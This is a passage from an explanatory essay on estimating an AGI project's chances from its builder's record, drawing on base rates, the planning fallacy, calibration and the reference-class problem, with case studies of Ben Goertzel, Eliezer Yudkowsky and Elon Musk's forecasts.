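# Judging an AGI Project's Chances from Its Builder's Past Record

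## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a computer system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. Several large companies and many smaller groups are trying to build one. Some of their founders also expect a singularity-level outcome, in which AI improves itself or speeds up research so much that it transforms the world.

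People who announce AGI projects have often announced others before. Suppose a builder (the person or team behind a design) has three times set a goal and a deadline, missed each deadline, and now says a fourth design will work. A funder must decide whether to pay for it, a rival must decide whether to change course, a regulator must decide whether rules are needed soon, and the builder must decide whether to work on it for another ten years. They all need at least a rough probability, because "it might work" is true at both 1 percent and 60 percent, and nobody should act the same way in both cases.

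Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, is a current example. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared the two forecasts and concluded that Musk had simply moved the date. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic, offered to bet a million dollars against each forecast and reports that Musk never responded. The comparison is a little unfair because the wording changed along with the date, and both forecasts were about AI in general rather than xAI's own work. But Musk also makes forecasts about his own designs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) that when a user on X asked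 in September 2026 how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, Musk answered that it would be Grok 5. How much should the earlier miss count against Grok 5?

### Base rates and the two views

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the present one. The base rate is the share of those cases that succeeded. If 50 of the last 100 people to take a driving test at a test centre passed, the base rate there is 50 percent. That is a sensible first guess at the next candidate's chance of passing if nobody knows anything about them yet.

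One should start from the class and adjust the guess as one learns more. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. If all one knows is that she lives in New York City, the best guess is the average for women in the city. If one then learns that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, one should raise the guess from that average.

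Taking the outside view means forecasting from the results of similar past cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. GreaterWrong's *Inside/Outside View* gives the example of someone with a deadline 30 days away. Taking the inside view, they expect to do a fifth of the work each day and finish in five days. If they instead took the outside view, they might recall that they finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, and expect to need the full 30 days.

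### The curriculum team

Kahneman lived through the best-known case of the two views conflicting. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's education ministry that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making. He assembled a team of experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After meeting on Friday afternoons for about a year, they had outlined the syllabus in detail, written a couple of chapters and taught a few trial lessons, and they felt that the project was going well.

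One Friday Kahneman asked everybody to write down, without discussing it, how long they would need to give the ministry a finished draft of the textbook. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

Kahneman then asked Fox about other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. Fox knew of quite a few. Thinking back to where they had stood at the same stage, he realised that some had never finished, about 40 percent by his estimate. The rest had all taken between seven and ten years, as far as he could recall. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skills and resources, Fox said it was slightly below average.

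The team talked for a few minutes and then carried on as if nothing had happened. The textbook took eight more years to finish. By then, Kahneman had long since left the team and the country, and the ministry's enthusiasm had faded. Nobody ever used the book.

Fox wrote down an estimate of about two years, like everybody else, although he already knew all the facts that made it absurd. Kahneman (2007) told the story to a group of business leaders and scientists in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, and one of them suggested that Fox had been tactful. Kahneman disagreed, saying that Fox had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman described Fox as one individual with two completely different views of the same problem.

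The story is thin evidence because it rests on one man's memory of an unstated number of teams. Kahneman admitted in 2007 that he had told it so many times he was unsure whether he remembered the event or the story, and he calls the accuracy of the eight-year figure a fluke. But the story does show what sort of answer the outside view gives. Fox gave separate figures for whether a team would finish (about 60 percent did) and when it would finish if it did. Every successful team he could remember was years late by the standard of the Friday estimates. For an AGI builder, then, a missed date is good evidence against the next date but weaker evidence that the promised system will never arrive.

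### Why plans run late

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or what it will cost, even when the planner knows that similar tasks have overrun. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) observed it in scientists and writers with long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that people often underestimate even when doing so hurts them. A builder can therefore sincerely predict a date that is far too early, despite knowing about the earlier misses and having every reason to get it right.

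Their explanation is partly arithmetic. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no union strikes and the weather holds. A planner who considers such hazards one by one will find each of them negligible, but with ten independent hazards of 10 percent each, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Adding extra time for delays seldom helps enough, because the planner starts from the optimistic figure and doesn't move far from it. The record of past projects already includes such mishaps, even the kinds nobody would have thought to list.

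Vivid detail makes a past record easier to ignore. In *The outside view*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004), who asked people to choose a treatment for a fictitious disease. Participants were given each treatment's success rate and a story about one patient. Only 39 percent chose a treatment that worked 90 percent of the time when its story ended badly, while 78 percent chose one that worked 30 percent of the time when its story ended well. An impressive demonstration of a new AI design could easily lead a funder to ignore the builder's record in the same way.

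None of this makes the details worthless. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a rule for combining them with the record:

estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what actually happened. Suppose books of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. If the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. An editor who did no better than a coin toss would have an r of zero and should forecast 4,000, even if they loved the book.

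(Anyone who looks up the rule should be careful which version they copy. The one that Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003, as Collins quotes it, has the weight the wrong way round. It takes an intuitive forecast of $95 million for a film, a class average of $40 million and a correlation of 0.6, and arrives at $62 million. The 1977 rule gives $73 million. On the 2003 arithmetic, a perfect predictor would count for nothing.)

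Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. It is also a rule for estimating quantities like sales, so it doesn't apply directly to a yes-or-no question such as whether a design will produce AGI. Its principle still applies, so enthusiasm for a design should move the estimate only as far as similar enthusiasm has predicted success before.

### Calibration

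Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain.

Most people do badly at this. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained some unknown figure, such as the population of a country. The true figure should have fallen outside the range 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters were an exception. When they gave ranges for the next day's temperature, they missed almost exactly as often as they had said they would. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to practice. Forecasters face similar conditions repeatedly and find out the next day whether they were right.

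An AGI builder makes few forecasts, their outcomes are known only years later, and often they include no number to check. Musk's 2024 guess came with a "probably", which might mean 55 percent or 90. One miss proves little, because a well-calibrated person who says "70 percent" should be wrong about three times in ten. Repeated misses are stronger evidence. If a builder gave each of three unrelated goals a 70 percent chance and missed all three, either the builder was overconfident or something with a chance of under 3 percent (0.3 cubed) happened.

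### Three sources of evidence

People arguing about a new AGI project tend to conflate three things: the builder's own record, the record of other builders, and the merits of the design. "This never works" could refer to any of them. A builder with a poor record may have a good design, and one with an excellent record may be working in a field where everybody has failed, on a design with an obvious flaw.

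A builder's own past is the closest comparison available and bears most directly on whether to believe the builder's predicted dates, but it is short. Other builders supply more cases, which give some evidence of how hard the goal has been for anyone, but their teams, budgets and methods were different. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off in forecasting a novel's sales. The novelist's earlier books are the most natural comparison, but the new one may fall outside their range, while the class of all hardcover novels may be too mixed to help the publisher much. Choosing the class is itself a difficult problem. The inside view concerns the merits of the design, including whether the mechanism makes sense and what the prototypes can do.

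In Kahneman's story, the outline and finished chapters were evidence about the design, and Fox's memories were evidence about other builders. Nobody mentioned an earlier curriculum by the same team. Such a curriculum would have been useful evidence, but it would have needed careful handling, because a builder's past failures are also part of the field's record. A critic who cites both records may be counting the same failures twice.

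### Why AGI is a hard case

Fox could remember quite a few curriculum teams, and everybody agreed on what a finished textbook was. AGI forecasters have fewer comparable projects to draw on, and they agree less about what would count as AGI.

There are few comparable projects, and most have no result yet. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 active projects in 37 countries, a count its compilers regard as a lower bound. The largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, so it's doubtful that they form one class. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still going in 2020. Those 57 were censored cases, meaning their outcomes were not yet known, so it would have been a mistake to score them as failures.

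People also disagree about what counts as success. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The competing definitions also measure different things. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, sets out four, based on economic value, efficiency of learning, the profile of cognitive abilities and the speeding up of research. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, while the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach thinks that a truly intelligent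 system would learn from far less data than today's models need. So two honest people could study the same builder's history and disagree about which goals the builder had missed.

A singularity-level outcome is even harder to judge because it has no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions are "essentially unique", such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia, where a forecaster has little to go on except the details. But they also warned that people see their own problem as more unusual than it is, especially when they are deeply involved in it. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, found the same strong tendency in decision makers generally. A builder who says that no past project is comparable might be right, but would probably say this even if comparable projects existed.

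Changing the question can sometimes make a forecast easier. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost, but easier to compare by the percentage by which they went over budget, since that depends on how realistic the planners were. Similarly, we can't look up how long it takes to build a machine that transforms the world, but we can begin to count how often people who promised a revolutionary technology by a certain date delivered it, and how late they were.

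## Defining success and recording what the builder has achieved

Counting how often a builder has delivered requires knowing what they promised and what would have counted as delivering it. The first step is therefore to define what "this design will succeed" means, and the second is to list the builder's earlier goals and their outcomes.

### Splitting success into claims

Someone who says that a design will succeed is usually making several claims at once:

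- The design works at all, so that somebody can build it and it does roughly what the builder intended.
- It reaches AGI.
- It gets there by a stated date.
- It gets there before any other design.
- A singularity-level outcome follows.

These claims can have very different probabilities. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a design has a 50 percent chance of working and, if it works, a 10 percent chance of reaching AGI. Its chance of reaching AGI at all is then 5 percent. If it would meet its deadline in 30 percent of the cases where it gets there, the chance of AGI on time is 1.5 percent. If a singularity-level outcome would follow AGI 60 percent of the time, the chance of that outcome, at any date, is 3 percent. A supporter who says "50 percent" and a sceptic who says "1.5 percent" could agree on every one of these figures and simply be answering different questions. (One can't just multiply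 in the chance of being first as well, because a design that arrives on time is also more likely to beat its rivals.)

Each claim needs a test that supporters and sceptics agree on beforehand. This is hard for AGI, even with a good benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goals and rules without written instructions. AGI Society reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when an adapter preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Two people who had bet on opposite sides of whether an AI would "pass ARC-AGI-3" could therefore both claim to have won. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also warns against taking a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did set a pass mark. They proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more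 would be strong evidence of generality, though their choice of tasks is open to dispute.

The test also has to specify which system must pass it. Within days of Huang and Brockman declaring that AGI had arrived, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. Crediting Astra with the whole achievement would combine the abilities of two systems.

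Being first matters a great deal to an investor who hopes to own the only AGI, but much less to a scientist who wants to know whether the theory behind a design is right. If Huang and Brockman are correct, it is too late for any other design to be first, though many could still work.

People also disagree about whether the singularity has already begun. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in July 2026 that humanity was now in it. In November, after AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the journalist Carl Franzen argued in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) that we had crossed a threshold but weren't in a "post-human Singularity" yet. His reason was that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.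 That suggests we could test for a singularity-level outcome by asking whether AI does all of this itself in most fields of research, with effects that people outside research can plainly see.

### Listing the earlier goals

The record of each earlier goal should include what the builder said and when, the deadline, how hard the goal was compared with the present one, and what happened. Difficulty matters because failing to finish a modest piece of software is a worse sign than failing to build a mind, but finishing such software is only weak evidence that the builder can build a mind.

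Goals with no outcome yet should stay on the list, marked as censored. Suppose a builder has announced five goals, met one, missed two, and is still working on two that aren't due. The success rate so far is one in three, not one in five, because unfinished goals shouldn't be counted as failures. But a goal the builder has pursued for eight years without success is different from one announced last month, so the list should show how long the builder has been working on each.

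It also helps to record the date and the goal separately. If somebody promised AGI by 2020 and is still working on it in 2026, they have missed the date, but the goal is censored because they may still reach it. A goal with no deadline can never be late, and stays censored until the builder reaches it or gives up. A conditional promise such as "five years, if we get the funding" is a fair forecast only if the builder says how much funding. Otherwise the builder can always say that the money fell short.

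### Ben Goertzel

Ben Goertzel has been trying to build a thinking machine since the 1990s, and he helped to organise AGI as a research field in the 2000s. He now leads SingularityNET, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, as Shapira notes in *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*. The AGI Society published the assessment of GPT-6 Astra above.

Goertzel's first AGI company, Webmind, closed on 2 April 2001. He described its history a week later in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001). He had started coding in April 1997 and raised seed money in early 1998, aiming to create and sell the world's first truly intelligent computer program. His theory treated a mind as a population of small agents that recognise patterns in one another and create new agents. He gave no exact deadline, saying only that real machine intelligence was taking longer than he had projected.

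He does describe two occasions on which the team thought it was nearly finished. In 1999 real intelligence seemed "just around the corner", but the code couldn't handle the growing complexity of the agents, and the team rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 the team again thought it was almost finished. Version 0.5, which it completed at the start of 2001, was the first to run all the parts together, but it was hundreds of times too slow for the team even to start teaching it. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and it ran too slowly for the team to do enough experiments to tune them.

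Goertzel blamed the closure partly on bad luck. A media company pulled out of a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, and then much of a replacement funding round fell through. He also blamed poor marketing and the lack of an easily sold spin-off product, and wished he had raised five years' funding at the start. He thought the research couldn't have gone faster, but that its slowness didn't have to lead to closure. Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge, had been running since 1984 without producing a thinking program either.

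This is a good explanation of why the company closed when it did, but a weaker one of why the machine couldn't think, since the rewrite and the speed problem both came while Webmind, which at one point had a staff of 130, was still paying its engineers. Goertzel called the engine three-quarters finished, which was also a kind of forecast about his own work. About 25 years later, neither he nor his colleagues have finished it.

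Webmind met some smaller goals. It built a program that used the news to predict financial markets, with good early test results by Goertzel's account, and a document classifier that attracted a few customers. These successes belong on the list as evidence that the team could write useful software, but they are only weak evidence that the full design would produce a mind.

His later company, Novamente, didn't end in a comparable collapse. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) recalls that Novamente and the Singularity Institute provided the seed money in 2008 for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began with Novamente's code. OpenCog did have a deadline. Its 2011 timeline placed "full-on human level AGI" in 2019 to 2021, after a series of developmental stages.

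That date passed without AGI. A critic on an AGI mailing list wrote in 2019 that two of the main components had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems, and that the central database had scaled poorly. Linas Vepstas, one of OpenCog's original developers, compared AGI research to astronomy, where anybody can look through binoculars but important discoveries take something like the Hubble telescope. The two largely agreed about the shortage of computing power, but not necessarily about what more of it would have achieved.

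Mind Matters' sceptical *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quotes a new forecast that Goertzel made in a 2020 interview with Forbes. He expected human-level AGI in five to twenty years. His own team could "fairly likely" get there in five to seven if it raised reasonable funding for Hyperon, the new version of OpenCog. He named money and unsuitable computing infrastructure as the main obstacles. OpenAI and Google had plenty of money and computing infrastructure, but he thought that they were wasting these resources on intellectual dead ends and that progress with deep neural networks would stall fairly soon.

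Goertzel's five to seven years for Hyperon end between 2025 and 2027, so nobody can yet say that forecast was wrong. His forecast about neural networks already looks bad. Astra, for example, scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. It's quite possible that the world will reach AGI within his twenty years by the route he dismissed, which would make him right about the date but not the design. He would dispute this, since he wrote in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* that simply scaling up today's language models probably wouldn't be enough.

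Hyperon is unfinished. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, describe it as a mostly from-the-ground-up rewrite of OpenCog that keeps similar conceptual principles. Goertzel presented it at the 2025 AGI conference as a practical path to AGI, and in early 2026 he still named it as his team's route. He was more careful about the date than before, calling a breakthrough to human-level AGI in 2026 "possible, not probable".

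A critic could count Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog as three failures, with Hyperon as a fourth attempt. A supporter could count them all as one attempt that has lasted almost thirty years, since Goertzel has pursued related ideas throughout and OpenCog inherited Novamente's code. Three independent failures would be stronger evidence against the next attempt than one long delay. It seems fairest to enter the underlying goal once, as censored, and each dated forecast separately. This isn't entirely favorable to Goertzel, because it treats Hyperon as the latest version of an idea that has already had decades of work.

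### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, began by trying to build it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999; revised 2000) proposed a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than humans and repeatedly redesign itself until it surpassed them. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which is a less demanding goal than transforming the world.

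Yudkowsky set a target of 2010 for AGI because he thought AI had to arrive by then to get ahead of nanotechnology, which he expected to be capable of destroying humanity. He said explicitly that 2010 was not the most likely date, and elsewhere in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate. The target is therefore evidence of his ambition and his fears, but the fact that he missed it is weak evidence about his calibration.

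His strategy didn't last long either. He had argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, and wanted open-source volunteers and a new AI industry to share the work. After he and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. He now thought a private team might succeed with fewer resources, and kept the old strategy as a fallback.

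In 2001 the institute forecast that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but no such AI appeared. At the time, the institute was developing Flare, a programming language for building it, and Yudkowsky was working on a theory of mind called *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, or LOGI.

Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher who knew Yudkowsky, brought up this history in a 2013 online argument with him about whether the institute, by then called MIRI, had a realistic chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky complained that people who reason from base rates can't tell which seemingly impossible feats are achievable. He offered his Harry Potter fan fiction as an example, asking who would have predicted that it would become the most popular on the internet and bring in Mathematical Olympiad winners to work for MIRI.

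Shulman asked when Yudkowsky had predicted it. He remembered hearing such claims only after the story was clearly in demand. Yudkowsky had also tried a rationality book and written exercises, and Shulman thought most of these efforts had wasted time but one had succeeded. He listed older projects that hadn't worked out: Flare, LOGI and the research around it, the open-source plan, commercial software, and the attempt to build an AI before a nanotechnology war without first working out how to make it safe. He also cited the institute's early management problems.

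Yudkowsky had other successes. He had scored eight out of eight on a quiz about which social programmes work, and he recalled getting nine out of ten right on a calibration test that asked for answers he was 90 percent sure of. A well-calibrated person would be expected to get nine, but ten questions are too few to show much. Yudkowsky said that he would usually just go ahead and let people explain his success afterwards. Shulman replied that Yudkowsky had said this before his failures too.

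Shulman was right about that. A success counts for much more if the builder wrote down the goal beforehand, along with their other goals at the time. Shulman's list has problems, though. It includes management trouble, which isn't a goal, and it counts both Flare and the larger AI project that Flare was a tool for, which comes close to counting one failure twice. He also credited Yudkowsky with exceptional verbal ability and said that MIRI's existence had been a good thing. But the clearest successes were in writing and recruitment, and he doubted that they showed an ability to solve much harder scientific problems.

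### Who compiles the list

The best-known list of Yudkowsky's mistakes came later, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, used six examples to argue that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of an AI catastrophe more weight than the views of other smart people who had thought hard about the subject.

Only two of the six were predictions he considered clearly wrong. One was Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and the other was the institute's forecast for its own AI. Three more concerned disputes that were still open, including whether AI progress would come suddenly and need little computing power. The last was that Yudkowsky hadn't publicly acknowledged his mixed record. For judging Yudkowsky as a builder, only the institute's AI counts as a failed project of his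 own, though the nanotechnology forecast is still useful evidence about his calibration.

Garfinkel called the examples in his list cherry-picked, said that a full review would surely look better, and thought there was about a 50 percent chance he would want to correct something. He also acknowledged that he hadn't read LOGI properly, that he hadn't read an earlier design document at all, and that Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the post.

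One angry critic compared the nanotechnology example to attacking somebody over a high-school essay. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time, and he asks readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The critic also said that anyone could make an equally damaging list for any other leading figure in the movement. He quoted the institute's forecast more fully than Garfinkel had, including the next sentence, in which the institute called it "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". The forecast was still wrong, but the institute had made it with much less confidence than Garfinkel's shorter quotation suggested.

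Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned Yudkowsky's age, and that founding an organisation and devoting years to a belief is hardly like writing a school essay. He also made the good point that old predictions are often the only ones whose outcomes we know. If we ignore everything a builder said more than fifteen years ago, we may have nothing left to score. The disavowal also doesn't cover everything, since according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky seems to have thought as late as 2005 that a successor to LOGI would let a very small team build AGI.

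The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected for a different reason. He argued that people who break new ground make bold claims, some of which will be wrong, so a method that penalises every error favours people who never say anything interesting. He agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought Yudkowsky's general direction deserved more attention than almost anyone else's. Garfinkel answered that whether someone is an unusually innovative thinker is a separate question from whether to trust their probabilities. This seems right for our purposes. Originality is a reason to look closely at a design, but a funder who needs a probability also has to know whether the builder's earlier confidence was justified.

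After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he should either have defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it, and that he should have explained where the examples came from. He had read a lot of old material, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, and then picked the examples that came to mind first. He realised that they were quite plausibly a biased sample, but hadn't wanted to spend the time on a thorough count. He was also willing to drop one of the disputed examples. He still thought that Yudkowsky tended towards dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss such records in public.

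The concession about sampling is the most serious for anyone who wants a success rate, since six examples chosen because they went badly can show that somebody makes mistakes but not how often. A better method is to choose the documents first, such as every plan and annual report an organisation published over ten years, and then record every goal in them before looking up the outcomes. Researchers should also keep the builder's caveats and ask the builder to correct the result. Builders' own accounts need the same care. Most of what we know about Webmind's engine comes from Goertzel, who was frank about his mistakes but was still trying to raise money for it.

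### Why the goals went unmet

The table below applies these rules to the main goals above. It is also a selection and omits many of the smaller goals.

| Goal | Announced | Deadline | Difficulty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: thinking machine at Webmind | 1997–98 | No exact date | AGI | Late by 2001, when the money ran out |
| Goertzel: market prediction program at Webmind | 1998 | No exact date | Far below AGI | Built, but hard to sell |
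| Goertzel: AGI through OpenCog | 2011 | 2019–21 | AGI | Missed the date; work continues in Hyperon |
| Goertzel: AGI through Hyperon | 2020 | 2025–27, if funded | AGI | Censored |
| Yudkowsky: seed AI through an open-source industry | 1999–2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | Beyond AGI | Strategy dropped after July 2000 |
| Yudkowsky: the institute's own AI | 2001 | 2005–20, probably 2008 or 2010 | Beyond AGI | Missed the date; plan abandoned |
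| Yudkowsky: the Flare language | 1999–2000 | No exact date | Far below AGI | Abandoned |

OpenCog missed its deadline, as the curriculum team did. In both cases, the miss is a better reason to doubt the next date (2027 at the latest for Hyperon) than to doubt that the design will ever reach AGI.

An abandoned plan is harder to interpret, because a builder can drop one for good reasons. Yudkowsky came to believe that his early plans had ignored the difficulty of making an AI safe and would have been dangerous if they had worked. His change of mind is almost no evidence about whether they would have worked. If a builder has dropped several plans, though, we should ask why we would expect them to finish this one.

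Running out of money is the kind of failure that reveals least about a design, provided that money really was the problem. One check is whether the technical work was on schedule until the money ran out. At Webmind it wasn't. A funding failure still matters if the next attempt depends on money in the same way. Goertzel's forecast for Hyperon does, so Webmind's history is relevant to it even if investors were wrong to stop funding Webmind.

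The most damaging thing a record can contain is a refuted idea that the new design relies on. Neither record contains a clear example. The nearest may be Yudkowsky's early belief that a small team could build AGI without much computing power. Garfinkel pointed out that progress in the following years depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. That makes the belief look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a route that needs less of both.

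An experiment that seems to refute an idea may only show that somebody tried it too early. Webmind's engineers wanted their system to learn language by extracting patterns from text. This approach worked badly, so they turned to databases of linguistic rules that experts had written by hand. Today's language models learn from text, using different methods and far more computing power. Somebody compiling Webmind's record in 2001 could reasonably, but wrongly, have listed "learning language from text alone" as a failed idea.

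## Choosing which past projects to compare

A film studio that wants to predict how a director's next film will do could look at the director's earlier films or at similar films by other people. Kahneman gave this example in 2023 when the podcaster Joseph Walker asked him how to choose a reference class. In Walker's *Daniel Kahneman*, a transcript of the interview, Kahneman says there isn't a single answer. One difficulty, which Walker had already noticed, is that the ideal class for predicting your own future would contain only people identical to you, which leaves a sample of one.

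Somebody judging an AGI project has the same choice between using the builder's own record and using other people's projects. If they use other people's, they must also decide whose projects to compare.

### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. The Victorian logician John Venn explained it with an imaginary man called John Smith. Suppose that 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, but only 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer do. If Smith is 30, lives in India and has cancer, he belongs to all three classes, and the estimate of his chance of surviving the year depends on which one is used.

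Venn thought the problem was mild when one class was contained in another. Members of a narrower class resemble Smith more closely, but there are fewer of them, so one should keep narrowing until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in resemblance. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) notes that people usually credit the philosopher Hans Reichenbach with the rule of using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

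The rule suits life insurers, who have records of a great many 30-year-old men, but it works badly for an AGI project. The narrow class of AGI projects by people who have failed at AGI before contains only a handful of cases. There are more AGI projects in general, but most have no outcome yet. Reliable statistics are available only for something as broad as software projects, and hardly any of those were attempts to build a mind. Venn had a similar problem with the chance of a house burning down. He wondered whether to count all buildings, only dwellings, or only houses with a lot of wood or with stoves, and concluded that we have to use whatever statistics we can get in sufficient numbers. Following his advice makes the estimate depend partly on which records people happened to keep.

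The choice is harder when neither class contains the other. Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people who lived in Madeira were harmed by it, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefited. To decide whether a consumptive Englishman should go, Venn would have followed the figures for consumptives, because a man's lungs probably have more to do with his health than his birthplace does. But he admitted that this reason came from outside the statistics, which were compatible with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying in Madeira or nearly all of them recovering.

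Grok 5 also fits more than one class. A sceptic could compare it with other systems promoted by people whose earlier AI forecasts had failed, and a supporter with other systems from companies that already make powerful models. The choice depends on whether the founder's forecasting record or the company's resources affect the outcome more. The resources probably matter more to whether the system works, and the record to whether it arrives when the founder says it will.

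Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99 percent if we compare him with everybody there, 10 percent if we compare him with the scouts, and 33 percent if we compare him with the Canadians. Taken together, the counts show that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert treat the choice between these figures as open. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so somebody must have been both, and that can only be Alfred. Despite this mistake, the general problem of choosing a comparison class remains. It helps to put the counts from different classes side by side before picking one, because together they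 may contain more information than any one of them alone.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every major account of probability, including the view that a probability is just a personal degree of belief. Versions of these accounts that avoid the problem do so by saying too little about what anyone should believe. The philosopher of medicine Arjun Devanesan applies the argument to doctors. A doctor who calls a patient's chance of recovery a personal credence still has to decide which facts about other patients should constrain it. Likewise, a funder who gives a project a 5 percent chance "on gut feeling" has no good reason to act on that figure unless something connects it to how such projects turn out.

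Roth and Tolbert offer a partial remedy for people who make many forecasts. Suppose a hospital has two models for predicting which patients will need readmission, and the models disagree about a large group of patients. The hospital can look up what happened to that group. At least one model must have been substantially wrong about it, and the hospital can correct that model and repeat the process. This check doesn't work for a single patient or a single AGI project. A fund that backed hundreds of research teams could use the method to find out whether budgets or personal records better predict which teams meet their ordinary milestones, but it couldn't test its forecasts of AGI itself this way because it would have at most a few successes to learn from.

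### Five possible classes

The table below gives five classes that people might use for a new AGI project.

| Reference class | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's own projects | How far to trust the builder's dates | Few cases, and the main goal may still be open |
| All AGI projects | A low chance for any one project | Most are unfinished, and people disagree about whether any has succeeded |
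| Ambitious technologies | A real chance of success, often late | People remember the successes and forget the failures |
| Startups | A substantial chance that the company closes first | A company can survive without AGI, or close despite a sound design |
| Predictions of a transformed world | A tiny chance of a singularity-level outcome | Prophets and engineers end up in the same class |

The broadest comparison group is all AGI projects. If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI has arrived, at least one project has succeeded, and one success among the 72 projects in the 2020 survey would be 1.4 percent. On a stricter definition, none has succeeded. Neither figure is a proper success rate, because so many of the other projects are still running. A success by OpenAI would also be evidence that similar methods can work, but it would show much less about whether Hyperon, which uses a very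 different method, can.

The class of ambitious technologies depends even more on who compiles it. Somebody who starts from the aeroplane, the atomic bomb and the moon landing will find a success rate of 100 percent, because these projects are famous for having worked. The class is useful only if it starts from all the projects people announced, including those now largely forgotten.

Startups are a good comparison for an investor who wants to know the chance of losing money, but a poor one for a scientist who wants to know whether a project will lead to a thinking machine. Webmind closed even though its market prediction program worked. If a better salesman had kept the company in business by selling that program, it would have counted as a successful startup but been no closer to a thinking machine.

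These classes therefore conflict less than they seem to, since they mostly bear on different claims.

### The argument over invented classes

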